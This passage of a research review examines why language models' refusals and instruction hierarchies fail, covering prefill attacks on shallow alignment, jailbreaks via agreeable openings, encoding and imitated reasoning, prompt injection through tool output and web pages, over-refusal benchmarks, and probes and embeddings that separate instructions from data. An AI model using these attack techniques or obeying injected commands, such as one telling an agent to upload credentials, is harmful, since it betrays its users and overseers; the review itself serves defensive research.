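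Direct preference optimisation is a partial exception, since the rejected response in a comparison can be a complete harmful answer. But the loss depends on the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Qi and colleagues note that a model can reduce this product to zero by suppressing only the first token.

### Gradient concentration and base-favoured tokens

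Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, blame next-token training itself. They argue that early tokens get stronger gradients because they have shorter dependency chains and influence every later prediction. They give a formula for the size of the gradient at each position but report no measurements of it.

I would expect the second effect to exist in some form, but the first is hard to square with how a transformer works.

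The loss at token 300 passes back through as many layers as the loss at token 1. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, and base models learn late positions well. Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position while fine-tuning Llama 2 Chat on harmful answers and found the largest at the first few tokens, but the loss was also highest there, which fits Lyu and colleagues' account at least as well.

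To find where safety training is incomplete, Bach and colleagues look for base-favoured tokens, which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. They counted about 45 of these early in a response in harmful contexts and about 30 in harmless ones. Later in the response, the counts were about 35 and 25. Most of the common ones were formatting tokens, such as line breaks, brackets and the end-of-text marker.

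This is a poor measure of unfinished training. Each model's probabilities add up to one, so if the two models differ at all, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the aligned model does. Those tokens include any dangerous word that training has successfully suppressed. The comparison also paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the aligned model from the earlier Llama 3 release, so some of the differences may come from the change in version.

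Their decoding experiment is more informative. At each step, they lowered the logit of every token the base model favoured, in proportion to the strength of that preference. This cut the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with four-token harmful openings from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on most general benchmarks changed by less than two points, though the score on ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language, fell by almost five.

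The intervention amplifies the existing difference between the aligned and base models. If it restores refusal after a harmful opening, the small difference that remains after that opening must still favor refusal. That is evidence against Young's prediction that late changes do nothing for recovery, although four tokens may be too few to reach the harm horizon. It isn't evidence for gradient concentration, because the intervention should work regardless of what made the difference small.

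### Training on recovery

If models fail after a harmful opening because they were never trained to recover from one, the obvious remedy is to train them to do so. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time the refusal came directly after the instruction, and otherwise it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also included harmless instructions with the model's original replies, to preserve its other behaviour.

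After this recovery training, the success rate of a five-token harmful opening fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and that of a 40-token opening fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. On the same set of instructions, the success rate of an attack that optimises text added to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness also fell, from 51.8% to 49.5%. This experiment is better evidence about the cause than any of the theorems, because the architecture and pretraining stayed the same and a small amount of the missing kind of data removed most of the failures after a harmful opening.

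However, what the model learns doesn't transfer fully to other positions. Lyu and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B Chat three kinds of extra training and tested each version with 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text, placed either at the start of the response or partway through a refusal. The table gives the range of attack success rates.

| Extra training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text inside a refusal |
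|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery from a bad start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery at varied positions | 7–21% | 3–6% |

A long refusal gave the model little protection against a harmful passage in the middle of it. This is evidence against the idea that only depth matters, and it supports Lyu and colleagues' broader point that models tend to continue whatever text came last. But they counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. This would include cases where the model drifted into harmless text, so the attack success rates probably overstate the harm.

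Young derives a mathematical version of the remedy, a penalty for giving too little probability to refusal-like words after a harmful passage. At positions beyond the harm horizon, the penalty adds a constant to the log-odds of recovering. If the base model would recover once in a million times, the constant must be about 13.8 to raise the chance to one half. The deeper the model is into a harmful answer, the larger the constant must be, because a refusal becomes a less natural continuation.

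*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports test results that fit this. When given the first 500 tokens of harmful answers, a recovery-trained version of Gemma 2 9B refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary aligned model.

Bach and colleagues trained models to suppress tokens favoured by the base model in harmful contexts, with results that varied a lot by model. The success rate of attacks using harmful openings fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5 7B. Targeting particular tokens added very little on Llama 2 7B Chat, where the rate was 0.5% with their method and 0.8% with Qi and colleagues' simpler recovery training.

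### Reasoning models and newer systems

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, so their first words don't have to commit them to an answer. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The training changed this short deliberation the most, as measured by KL divergence at each token. When the researchers forced a decision to refuse, every reply was safe, even before training.

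This fits Young's framework well, with most of the harm information at the decision rather than the first word. The control is still shallow in the sense that a short stretch of text determines the rest. Ma and colleagues use this in one version of their method, which trains only the tokens up to the decision and not the reply that follows. Their main version raised the Llama model's share of safe responses across five sets of multi-turn conversations from 59.9% to 90.4%. Over-refusal on one benchmark also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4%, so the model had become more cautious as well as better at judging requests.

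Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAVeR²* that a model may reveal dangerous details in its reasoning and then decline to answer, so a refusal doesn't guarantee a harmless response. Their training method scores both the reasoning and the answer for harmful content, and checks that the two agree. With a reward like that, tokens throughout the response can change the score, so by Young's formula the gradient needn't vanish after the opening.

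Refusal training in recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, is mostly still shallow. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 of these models from six providers and found that forcing the opening words of a reply could draw harmful responses from every one. They also found that larger models were generally no safer.

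There is less evidence on closed models. Outsiders can't repeat the token-by-token comparison without the base model, which companies rarely release, so they must rely on forced openings where the provider allows them. Zhang and colleagues tested one closed model, Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and it kept refusing after longer forced openings than the open models did. The open models went from refusing nearly every request to refusing fewer than 10% after 25 tokens of a harmful answer, while Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell below 25% after 100 tokens.

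When Zhang and colleagues inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant message into the middle of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens. The model could still recognise the harm and refuse deep into a response, but it mostly did so at what looked like the start of a reply.

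## Experiments that change only the prompt

When Zhang and colleagues inserted the opening of an assistant message into a harmful answer, they changed Claude Sonnet 4's input but not the model. Many studies of instruction-following and refusal work this way. They are easy to run, and they work on closed models, because the researcher only has to send text and read the reply. But they don't vary the architecture, pretraining or post-training that shaped the model. Such an experiment can show which feature of the input triggers a failure, but attributing the failure to a stage of training takes a further argument.

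### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The best-known argument of this kind is from 2023. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes for jailbreaks.

One proposed cause of refusal failures is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make the first two objectives conflict with the third. For example, a user may make a harmful request and ask the model to begin its reply with a cheerful sentence of agreement. Instruction training makes the model more likely to write that sentence, and pretraining then makes it more likely to continue with an answer than with a sudden refusal.

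The second cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore understand a request written in a form it never learned to refuse, such as a computer encoding of the words.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Their main set had 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They labelled the replies by hand. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered none.

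The most useful results compare a jailbreak with a near-copy that lacks the feature thought to make it work. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when told to begin with an agreeable opening, but only 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting. It answered 25% when told not to use common refusal phrases, and none when those rules were reversed. So the content of the added instruction mattered. However, the samples are small (22% is seven requests and 6% is two), and Claude v1.3 refused every request under both openings.

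GPT-4 answered 34% of requests when both the request and the reply were encoded, and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. When only the request was encoded, they answered 9% and 0%. The difference suggests that refusal depends on the first words of the reply as well as on the request, as in shallow alignment. An unfamiliar request alone wouldn't explain why encoding the reply mattered so much.

Combining several methods worked best. One combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude v1.3, and it did about as well on 317 further requests not used to design it.

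Wei and colleagues predicted from these results that larger models would not fix either problem, and that new abilities would bring new weaknesses. GPT-4, for example, already answered encoded requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read. The second prediction has held up well. By 2025 the standard jailbreaks had mostly stopped working on OpenAI's models, succeeding only 0–4% of the time on the six that Ye and colleagues examined. But these models write out their reasoning, and text that imitated this reasoning succeeded on 17–52% of harmful requests with the GPT-5 models and on more than 80% with the other three. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also reports support for mismatched generalisation, from a test of whether combining attacks works on a model that resists each one alone.

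Qi and colleagues removed most failures after a forced harmful opening with a small amount of recovery training, without changing pretraining. This seems to weaken Wei and colleagues' claim that competing objectives are built into the training objective. It suggests the model mainly lacked examples of recovery, which would make these failures a case of mismatched generalisation too. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

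### Conflicts between system and user instructions

Judging whether a reply is harmful takes a person or another model. A test of the instruction hierarchy can avoid this by using contradictory instructions that a program can check. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses six pairs of such instructions. For example, the system prompt might require at least ten sentences and the user message fewer than five. The study combines each pair with 100 writing tasks and also swaps which instruction comes from the system and which from the user, which gives 1,200 conflicts.

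The six models, all from 2024, followed the instructions 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when given them one at a time. When instructions conflicted, they followed the system's instruction in only 9.6% to 45.8% of replies on average. GPT-4o mini did best and Qwen 2.5 7B worst.

Some of this was a preference for one kind of output. When Geng and colleagues put both conflicting instructions in the user message, all the models favoured lower case over capitals and at least ten sentences over fewer than five. They differed on word limits, with Qwen 2.5 7B strongly favouring short replies and Llama 3.1 8B long ones. The preference for lower case plausibly comes from pretraining, since most text is written that way, but a prompt experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training.

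The models did much better when the prompt labelled the two instructions and stated which one should take priority. Llama 3.1 70B went from 14.2% to 75.8%, and to 79.7% when that statement was in the user message. It could apply a stated ranking but didn't reliably infer one from the role tags.

These comparisons don't show how much the system role itself contributes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) measured that by running 41 conflicts on eight models twice, once with the two conflicting instructions in different roles and once with both in the user message. The system role raised compliance by 45 percentage points for Gemma 4 31B but lowered it by 29 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

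So the tags do affect Llama's behaviour, but in the wrong direction. Part of the drop may have occurred because the task was always in the user message, so moving an instruction to the system text also moved it away from the task. The system role made almost no difference for Gemma 3 27B, probably because of its formatting software rather than the network. That software has no system role and pastes system text into the user's turn.

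Newer models do better on average but vary enormously. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. In some conflicts the user contradicted the system text, and in others a tool's output contained a hidden instruction. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which the higher-ranking instruction prevailed. Its last two columns cover injected commands to change the form of the reply and injected commands to disclose information.

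| Model | System over user | User over tool | Tool: form of reply | Tool: disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GLM 5 | 86.3 | 71.9 | 38.0 | 90.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 | 52.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Mean of 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.3 |

The top scores show that no feature shared by all chat models forces them to fail these particular tests. In the last two columns, GLM 5 and the average model ignore a command to answer in another language less reliably than a command to leak a record. A model that treated all tool output as data would ignore both equally reliably. Ye and colleagues distinguish between perceiving a text's role and recognising a familiar type of attack, and these models seem to be doing more of the latter. The gap could also mean that they treat a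 change of language as too harmless to resist.

Some of the failures come from how the model is deployed. Adding a detailed warning about tool output to the system prompt raised Grok 4.20's score on the tool conflicts from 31.0% to 88.9%, so a company using Grok could have prevented most of these failures with a paragraph of text. The same warning raised Qwen 3 235B's score only from 5.4% to 5.5%.

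Training also helped in *IH-Challenge*, by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026). Reinforcement learning on simple conflicts that a program could grade raised GPT-5 Mini's average across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The team kept the tasks simple because a model that fails a hard task may just be bad at it.

A low score isn't always a failure by the developer's standard. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that Claude's instruction hierarchy is explicitly non-strict, unlike OpenAI's chain of command. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found a bias in models acting as judges, which tend to prefer the reply that follows the user and breaks the system's rule. This is a good reason to check replies with a program instead.

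### The same sentence as an instruction or as data

Another kind of experiment keeps the sentence the same and moves it from the instructions to the data. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) define a separation score for a model $g$ with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\;g(s+x,\,d)\big)\big].$$

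Here $s$ is a task, $d$ is the data and $x$ is a probe (a short extra request). $D$ measures the difference between the model's two distributions over replies. If moving the probe makes no difference, the score is zero.

Nobody can compute the exact score for a real model, so the practical score relies on a word that should appear only if the model carries out the probe. For example, the task might be to classify the sentiment of a product review, while the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the reply contains the word "murder", the model answered the probe. Of the probes that the model answers when they are in the instructions, the score is the percentage that it doesn't answer when they are in the data.

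On 9,160 such items, GPT-4 scored 20.8%, meaning that of the probes it answered as instructions, it also answered about four in five when they were in the data. Phi-3 mini scored lowest, at 13.3%, and Gemma 2B highest, at 73.2%. Gemma 2B's high score is not very impressive, because the model answered only 36.7% of the probes even when they were instructions. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to do two tasks at once, a difficulty that looks like good separation.

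The models have no separate input for data, so the researchers put instructions in the system text and data in the user message. But chat models are supposed to answer users, so it isn't clear that they should ignore an extra question in a user message. When the prompt stated which block was data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3%. The model was the same, so most of its original failures came from how the prompt presented the text. GPT-4 still answered hundreds of probes despite being told not to, and its score may be inflated because it had helped to write the test.

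The same kind of prompt raised the average separation score of seven open models only from 37.5% to 52.6%. Fine-tuning raised it to 95.5%, but the models then answered only 50.0% of the probes placed in the instructions, down from 67.8%. They had partly learned to ignore such questions wherever they appeared. In the later ASIDE study, Zverev and colleagues improved separation scores by changing how the network represents data, without dedicated safety training. Training and architecture can both change this score, so we can't tell from a low score which is at fault.

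### Instruction load

A model can also drop a valid instruction when nothing contradicts it, because it has too many to follow. In a programming example from *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on line length 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, and Claude 3.5 did so 97% of the time. With five more rules, they followed all six only 20% and 2% of the time, respectively. If a model followed each of six rules 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all six in 83% of replies. Unless the other five rules were much harder, the rules must have interfered with one another.

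In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to measure load using equally difficult instructions. GPT-4o mini had to rewrite meaningless text using a list of rules, each replacing one word with another. It got 95% of the replacements right with up to about 37 or 38 rules. When every word needed replacing, the limit was about 18 or 19.

Moving the rules to another part of the prompt doesn't solve the problem. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, their format, and whether they appeared in the system prompt or the user message. According to Kutomanov, by 80 rules almost no reply from any of the five models obeyed all of them, regardless of format or placement.

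Long conversations have a similar effect. Kutomanov describes a test called SEQUOR, in which compliance fell over 50 turns by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. In another test, MMMT-IF, requirements on the reply built up over up to 20 turns. Repeating all of them at the end of the input raised compliance by 22.3 points. The models could carry out those requirements, so much of the difficulty was in finding and using instructions from far back in the conversation.

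*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* tests how models handle many instructions with different priorities. Its prompts attach a written priority number to each instruction, with up to 12 levels in one message, and the model must follow the higher-priority instruction in every conflict. The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% of the 853 tasks entirely right. Accuracy fell as the number of levels increased, even when the number of instructions the model had to follow stayed the same. For five of six models, slightly changing the priority numbers while keeping their order flipped the result on at least 8% of the coding tasks. All the conflicts were inside a single message, so these failures can't come from misreading a role tag. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at a high reasoning setting.

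*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (ICML 2026) found that adding neutral instructions can make models of various types and sizes refuse harmful requests less often. Wei and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2023. When they surrounded each harmful request with unrelated ones, GPT-4 answered 44% of the harmful requests and Claude v1.3 answered 47%.

They classed this as mismatched generalisation, reasoning that safety training hadn't covered such prompts. The 2026 paper presents it as a conflict between following instructions and being safe, which is closer to competing objectives. A third possibility is that an overloaded model fails to refuse for the same reason it misses other requirements. All three explanations predict a fall in the refusal rate, so a fall can't distinguish between them.

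### Whether refusal follows wording or meaning

If refusal depends on meaning, a model should answer a harmless question that contains an alarming word and refuse a harmful one in an unfamiliar form.

*XSTest* (2023) uses 450 prompts. It pairs safe prompts, such as one about how to "kill" a computer process, with unsafe ones (*CourtGuard*, 2026). A model that refuses both prompts in a pair is probably reacting to the words. The *XSTest* team read every reply and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. A reply that only offers an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, counts as a full refusal.

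*OR-Bench* (2024) generates such prompts automatically in large numbers. It counts a reply as over-refusal when the model declines a prompt that has a safe, plausible answer. Its examples include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. Reasonable developers could disagree about whether a model should answer the second, so an over-refusal rate partly measures whether a model's policy matches the benchmark's. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds 580 prompts in which the words likely to trigger a refusal are marked, and a set of longer conversations that test whether a model takes context into account.

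Good evidence suggests that models sometimes refuse a request because of its form rather than its content. Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request that Wei and colleagues put in a role-play, but it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play. Guo and colleagues rewrote harmless requests to look forbidden, for instance by asking for a password that the system text described as not confidential. GPT-5 Mini handled 79% of these correctly before they trained it and all of them afterwards. On a similar test from another source, it scored 91% before and 90% after, so the improvement may not extend far beyond the kind of example it trained on. Finding out whether the original rewards taught models to refuse based on form would require retraining.

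In *Jailbroken*, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused encoded requests less often than plain requests with the same meaning.

The choice of ordinary language also affects compliance, at least with the instruction hierarchy. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tested 13 models on the same conflicts translated into six languages. It divided each model's score with a conflict by its score without one, so that general weakness in a language wouldn't count against the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 71% of its performance when the higher-ranking instruction was in English, but only 56–60% when it was in another language. GPT-5 stayed above 95% in every language, so compliance doesn't have to depend this much on the language of the instructions.

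Compliance was higher for 12 of the 13 models when the two instructions were in different languages, and the average increase across all 13 was three points. Moon and colleagues suggest that the difference in language helps a model tell the two levels apart.

### Misreading the source and ignoring it

That suggestion assumes that the models have trouble identifying the source of an instruction, which the results don't establish. Ye and colleagues point out that when a model obeys the wrong text, it may have misread the source, or it may have read the source correctly and ignored the hierarchy. If the company's assistant emails the project notes because a web page told it to, the email is the same in both cases. Clearer marking of sources would help a model that misreads the source, but it would do little for one that identifies the source correctly and gives it the wrong rank.

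Prompt experiments can narrow down the possible causes of a failure. Tests with a single instruction rule out simple inability, and replies occasionally show that the model noticed a conflict. When Geng and colleagues tested conflicting instructions, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly mentioned the contradiction in 15.9% of its replies. In half of those it still followed only the user, so it hadn't overlooked the conflict in those cases. GPT-4o mentioned the contradiction in 12.0% of replies and then almost never followed only the user, which Geng and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. Mentioning a conflict doesn't show, however, that the model has identified which instruction came from the system.

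Looking inside the model helps only if we measure the right thing. Using Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states just before it replied, Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted with 97% accuracy which instruction it would follow, compared with 80% using features of the prompt alone. Their probe detects the coming decision, which could rest on a correct or mistaken reading of the source.

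## Measurements of how a model identifies who is speaking

Testing whether a model has misidentified the source of a text requires a probe that responds to the source itself, not to the text's style or the model's upcoming decision. Ye and colleagues built probes for this purpose and concluded that models identify a speaker mainly by the text's style, even when the role tag indicates a different speaker.

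### How role probes work

Ye and colleagues took 250 passages from large collections of web text, none of them written as instructions or conversation. They made five copies of each passage and wrapped one copy in each of the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags, which gave 1,250 sequences per model. They ran the sequences through the model, collected the hidden states of the passage's tokens but not the tags' tokens, and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict which tag surrounded a token.

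All five copies contain the same words, so the probe can't rely on style or content and has to learn how a tag affects the hidden states of the text after it. Position could also reveal the role, since a reasoning model's reply always follows its reasoning, so the team added random filler text to even out the positions. They also required each probe to recognise the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, which were not in its training data.

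The probe gives each token a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "userness" and that of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

### Style against tags

They first tested the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. With correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's replies. When they removed all the tags, the reasoning still averaged 83%. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning averaged 85% CoTness and 2% userness.

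That test covered one conversation on one model, but a broader test used 200 real conversations and four models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen3 30B). With correct tags, the users' messages averaged 84% to 100% userness, depending on the model. Inside tool tags, the messages still averaged 76% to 88% userness, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. The tags had some effect, but much less than the style.

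Ye and colleagues tested whether this affects behaviour by varying their jailbreak's imitated reasoning, which concludes that a forbidden request is allowed. The quality of the argument made little difference, with absurd justifications succeeding 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when another model rewrote the text in ordinary prose and kept the argument, average success across six models fell from 61% to 10%.

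The probe results on gpt-oss-20b were consistent with this. The imitation averaged 79% CoTness, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten version. Across 626 attempts with both versions, the attack succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% of the time in the group with the highest.

A second experiment on the same model tested ordinary prompt injection. An agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a file of credentials. The researchers kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 framings, some of which stated that it came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

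### Whether the misreading causes the failure

In the rewriting experiment, Ye and colleagues changed the style and kept the argument the same, so the fall in the success rate is good evidence that style affects it, not just that the two are correlated. The rise from 9% to 90% is weaker evidence because the 626 attempts include both originals and rewrites, and part of the rise is just the difference between those two groups.

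Rewriting only the pronouns lowered CoTness from 79% to 75% and success from 61% to 58%, while rewriting only the sentence structure lowered them to 42% and 26%. In the agent experiment, userness also predicted success among framings that declared the same role. In the fitted model, an extra 10 percentage points of userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

These results do not prove that style affects compliance by changing how the model identifies the role. Imitated reasoning could raise CoTness and separately make compliance more likely, for example because text that concludes "this is allowed" usually precedes an answer. A direct test would keep the text fixed and change only the internal signal for role.

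*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) put the same command in a user message either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise. The difference between the average hidden states in these two cases gave a direction from "data" towards "instruction". Shifting Qwen 2.5 7B's hidden states at layer 24 back towards "data" reduced the success rate of injected commands on the paper's controlled tasks from 46% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on harmless ones.

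However, the "role" direction seems to carry more than role. In another test, Yu and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which one user asked for the weather and the other for a calculation. Swapping only the component along this direction between the prompts changed the model's choice of tool in 82–98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. Both requests were genuine instructions, so swapping a signal for role alone should not have changed the choice.

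A linear probe is also limited in what it can find. Ye and colleagues assume that roles correspond to directions in hidden-state space. Their probe learned the direction that tags produce in neutral web text, and style evidently moves hidden states along that direction too. The tag could still leave a separate trace elsewhere, which a probe trained on text with conflicting tags and styles might detect. Their result therefore shows that style overwhelms one readable signal for the tag, but not that the model has lost the tag altogether.

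The models were all open-weight and had between 20 and 120 billion parameters. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) extended the evidence to Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B with an adapted probe that measured how much injected text resembled system text. They report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input (0.5 is chance). AUROC was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma for successful attacks, and 0.63 on Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma for unsuccessful ones.

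The association therefore holds on newer models, but a measure of how far attention shifts away from the user's task scored higher, at 0.95 and 0.89 for successful attacks. Outsiders can't run either measurement on closed models, including those that ignored almost every injected command in McCauley and colleagues' tests.

### Misreading and disobedience

Ye and colleagues argue that a model obeys instructions in a web page because it mistakes the page's text for the user's. Other measurements suggest that a model can fail even when it has the right information.

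Yu and colleagues' probes distinguished commands from data in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when the test data reversed the link between role and quotation marks in the training data. A classifier that used only features such as length, position and punctuation scored 0.51. The probes' success is compatible with the role-confusion result because the two teams measured different tokens. Ye and colleagues read the hidden states of the injected text, while Yu and colleagues read the last token before the model acts, by which point the model has processed the request to summarise a note. The hidden states of an injected command might therefore resemble those of user text while the model still has the information that the command belongs to a note.

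More direct evidence comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which used probes to detect, before the model started its reply, whether the latest tool result contained an injection. Gupta and Tembey summarise its results for 634 turns on Qwen3 8B in which the probe detected the injection. In 47.0% of them, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took an action that did nothing to defend against it. In another 30.9%, it didn't discuss the risk.

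A failure to notice can't explain the first group. The second is harder to interpret, because a probe's success doesn't show that the model detected an attack. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that probes trained on the standard data can learn position, length or formatting instead of the injection. When tested on clean copies and look-alikes, these probes flagged most of the harmless cases.

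Conflicts between system and user instructions show a similar gap. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) found stronger internal signs of conflict between system and user instructions than between social cues such as authority or consensus, yet the models consistently resolved only the social conflicts. After predicting Llama 3.1 8B's choices, Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried to change them by pushing the model's hidden states along the average of four directions, each fitted to one kind of conflict. Compliance with the system text rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance only to 15.6%, so the model doesn't necessarily act on a signal that is easy to read.

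Both kinds of failure probably occur. Role confusion explains imitated reasoning well, since style had such a large effect there, but it doesn't explain well why a model would write that a web page is trying to manipulate it and then carry on.

### Marking the source of every token

If models misidentify the source of text because tags are too weak a signal, a stronger signal should help. Two teams strengthened the signal by making each token's embedding depend on its source.

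Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, gave every token a label $h_m$ for its source: system, user, data or the model's own output. The network learns one vector for each label and adds it to the ordinary embedding of the token $x_m$:

$$e_m = E^{\text{tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{seg}}[h_m].$$

The layers above then process the sum as usual. Every token receives the source label directly, so the label doesn't have to spread from a few tags at the boundaries. The change adds only four vectors, which the model learns during fine-tuning.

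With Llama 2 13B and ordinary instruction data, segment embeddings raised average resistance to injections from 50.6%, with special delimiter tokens alone, to 66.4%. But adding examples of injections to the training data, without changing the network, raised it to 99.2%. After that training, segment embeddings could add little against familiar attacks, but they raised resistance from 82.9% to 90.3% when the injected text appeared in new places. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

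ASIDE, by Zverev and colleagues, uses a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. It splits the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that $(a,b)$ becomes $(-b,a)$. Instruction tokens keep their original embeddings. The rotation preserves the length of each embedding and the angles between data tokens, so the model can reuse much of what it learned in pretraining. The model then adapts through fine-tuning on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, none of which teach it to resist attacks.

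ASIDE improved separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over models that had the same fine-tuning plus special tokens and a prompt stating which text was data. On one set of injections in text, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. Segment embeddings gave almost no improvement over the same baseline. This looks inconsistent with Wu and colleagues' results, but the training data and baseline differed, and an extra label adds less when the prompt already identifies the data.

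Zverev and colleagues also ran a kind of test that the role-confusion experiments lack. They took an instruction hidden in the data and gave it the embeddings of instruction tokens, but left its wording unchanged. A fine-tuned ASIDE model then followed the instruction almost twice as often. The source label therefore directly affects whether the model follows an instruction, at least in a model that has such a label.

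The best evidence that the architecture contributes to prompt injection is that failures became less common when the network's input changed and the training data stayed the same. But the results for Llama 3.1 8B show that the architecture doesn't explain every failure. With ASIDE, a linear probe could perfectly separate the model's instruction and data tokens from the first layer, yet the model still obeyed commands in the data. Attack success on text injections fell from 13.6% to 4.1%, but on another benchmark it only fell from 43.3% to 41.3%.

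A likely reason is that the model's training had not taught it what to do with a command in the data. A separate embedding distinguishes instructions from data, but the model still has to learn how to handle commands that appear in the data.

### Position as a substitute for role

Training a model to distinguish roles doesn't always work. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modelled on *The Instruction Hierarchy*. When a user message told the fine-tuned model to ignore the developer's constraints, it refused 99.8% of the time, as it should. When the same sentence was in the system text, where it had authority, the model still refused 99.2% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user message and 74% when it was in the system text, so the training had made it less sensitive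 to where the sentence came from.

Wang and colleagues studied what models learn when memorising attacks can't help them. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples in which the system text set a task and the user text could be read as either data or a new request. They trained the model to treat the user text as data, then tested it on attacks unlike anything in the training set.

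The model first learned to identify the speaker by the type of task. When Wang and colleagues swapped the system and user texts, its output hardly changed, because it still carried out whichever task resembled the system instructions in its training data. Adding swapped examples to that data removed much of this problem. For example, when tested with attempts to extract the system text, the model's share of correct responses rose from 33% to 96%.

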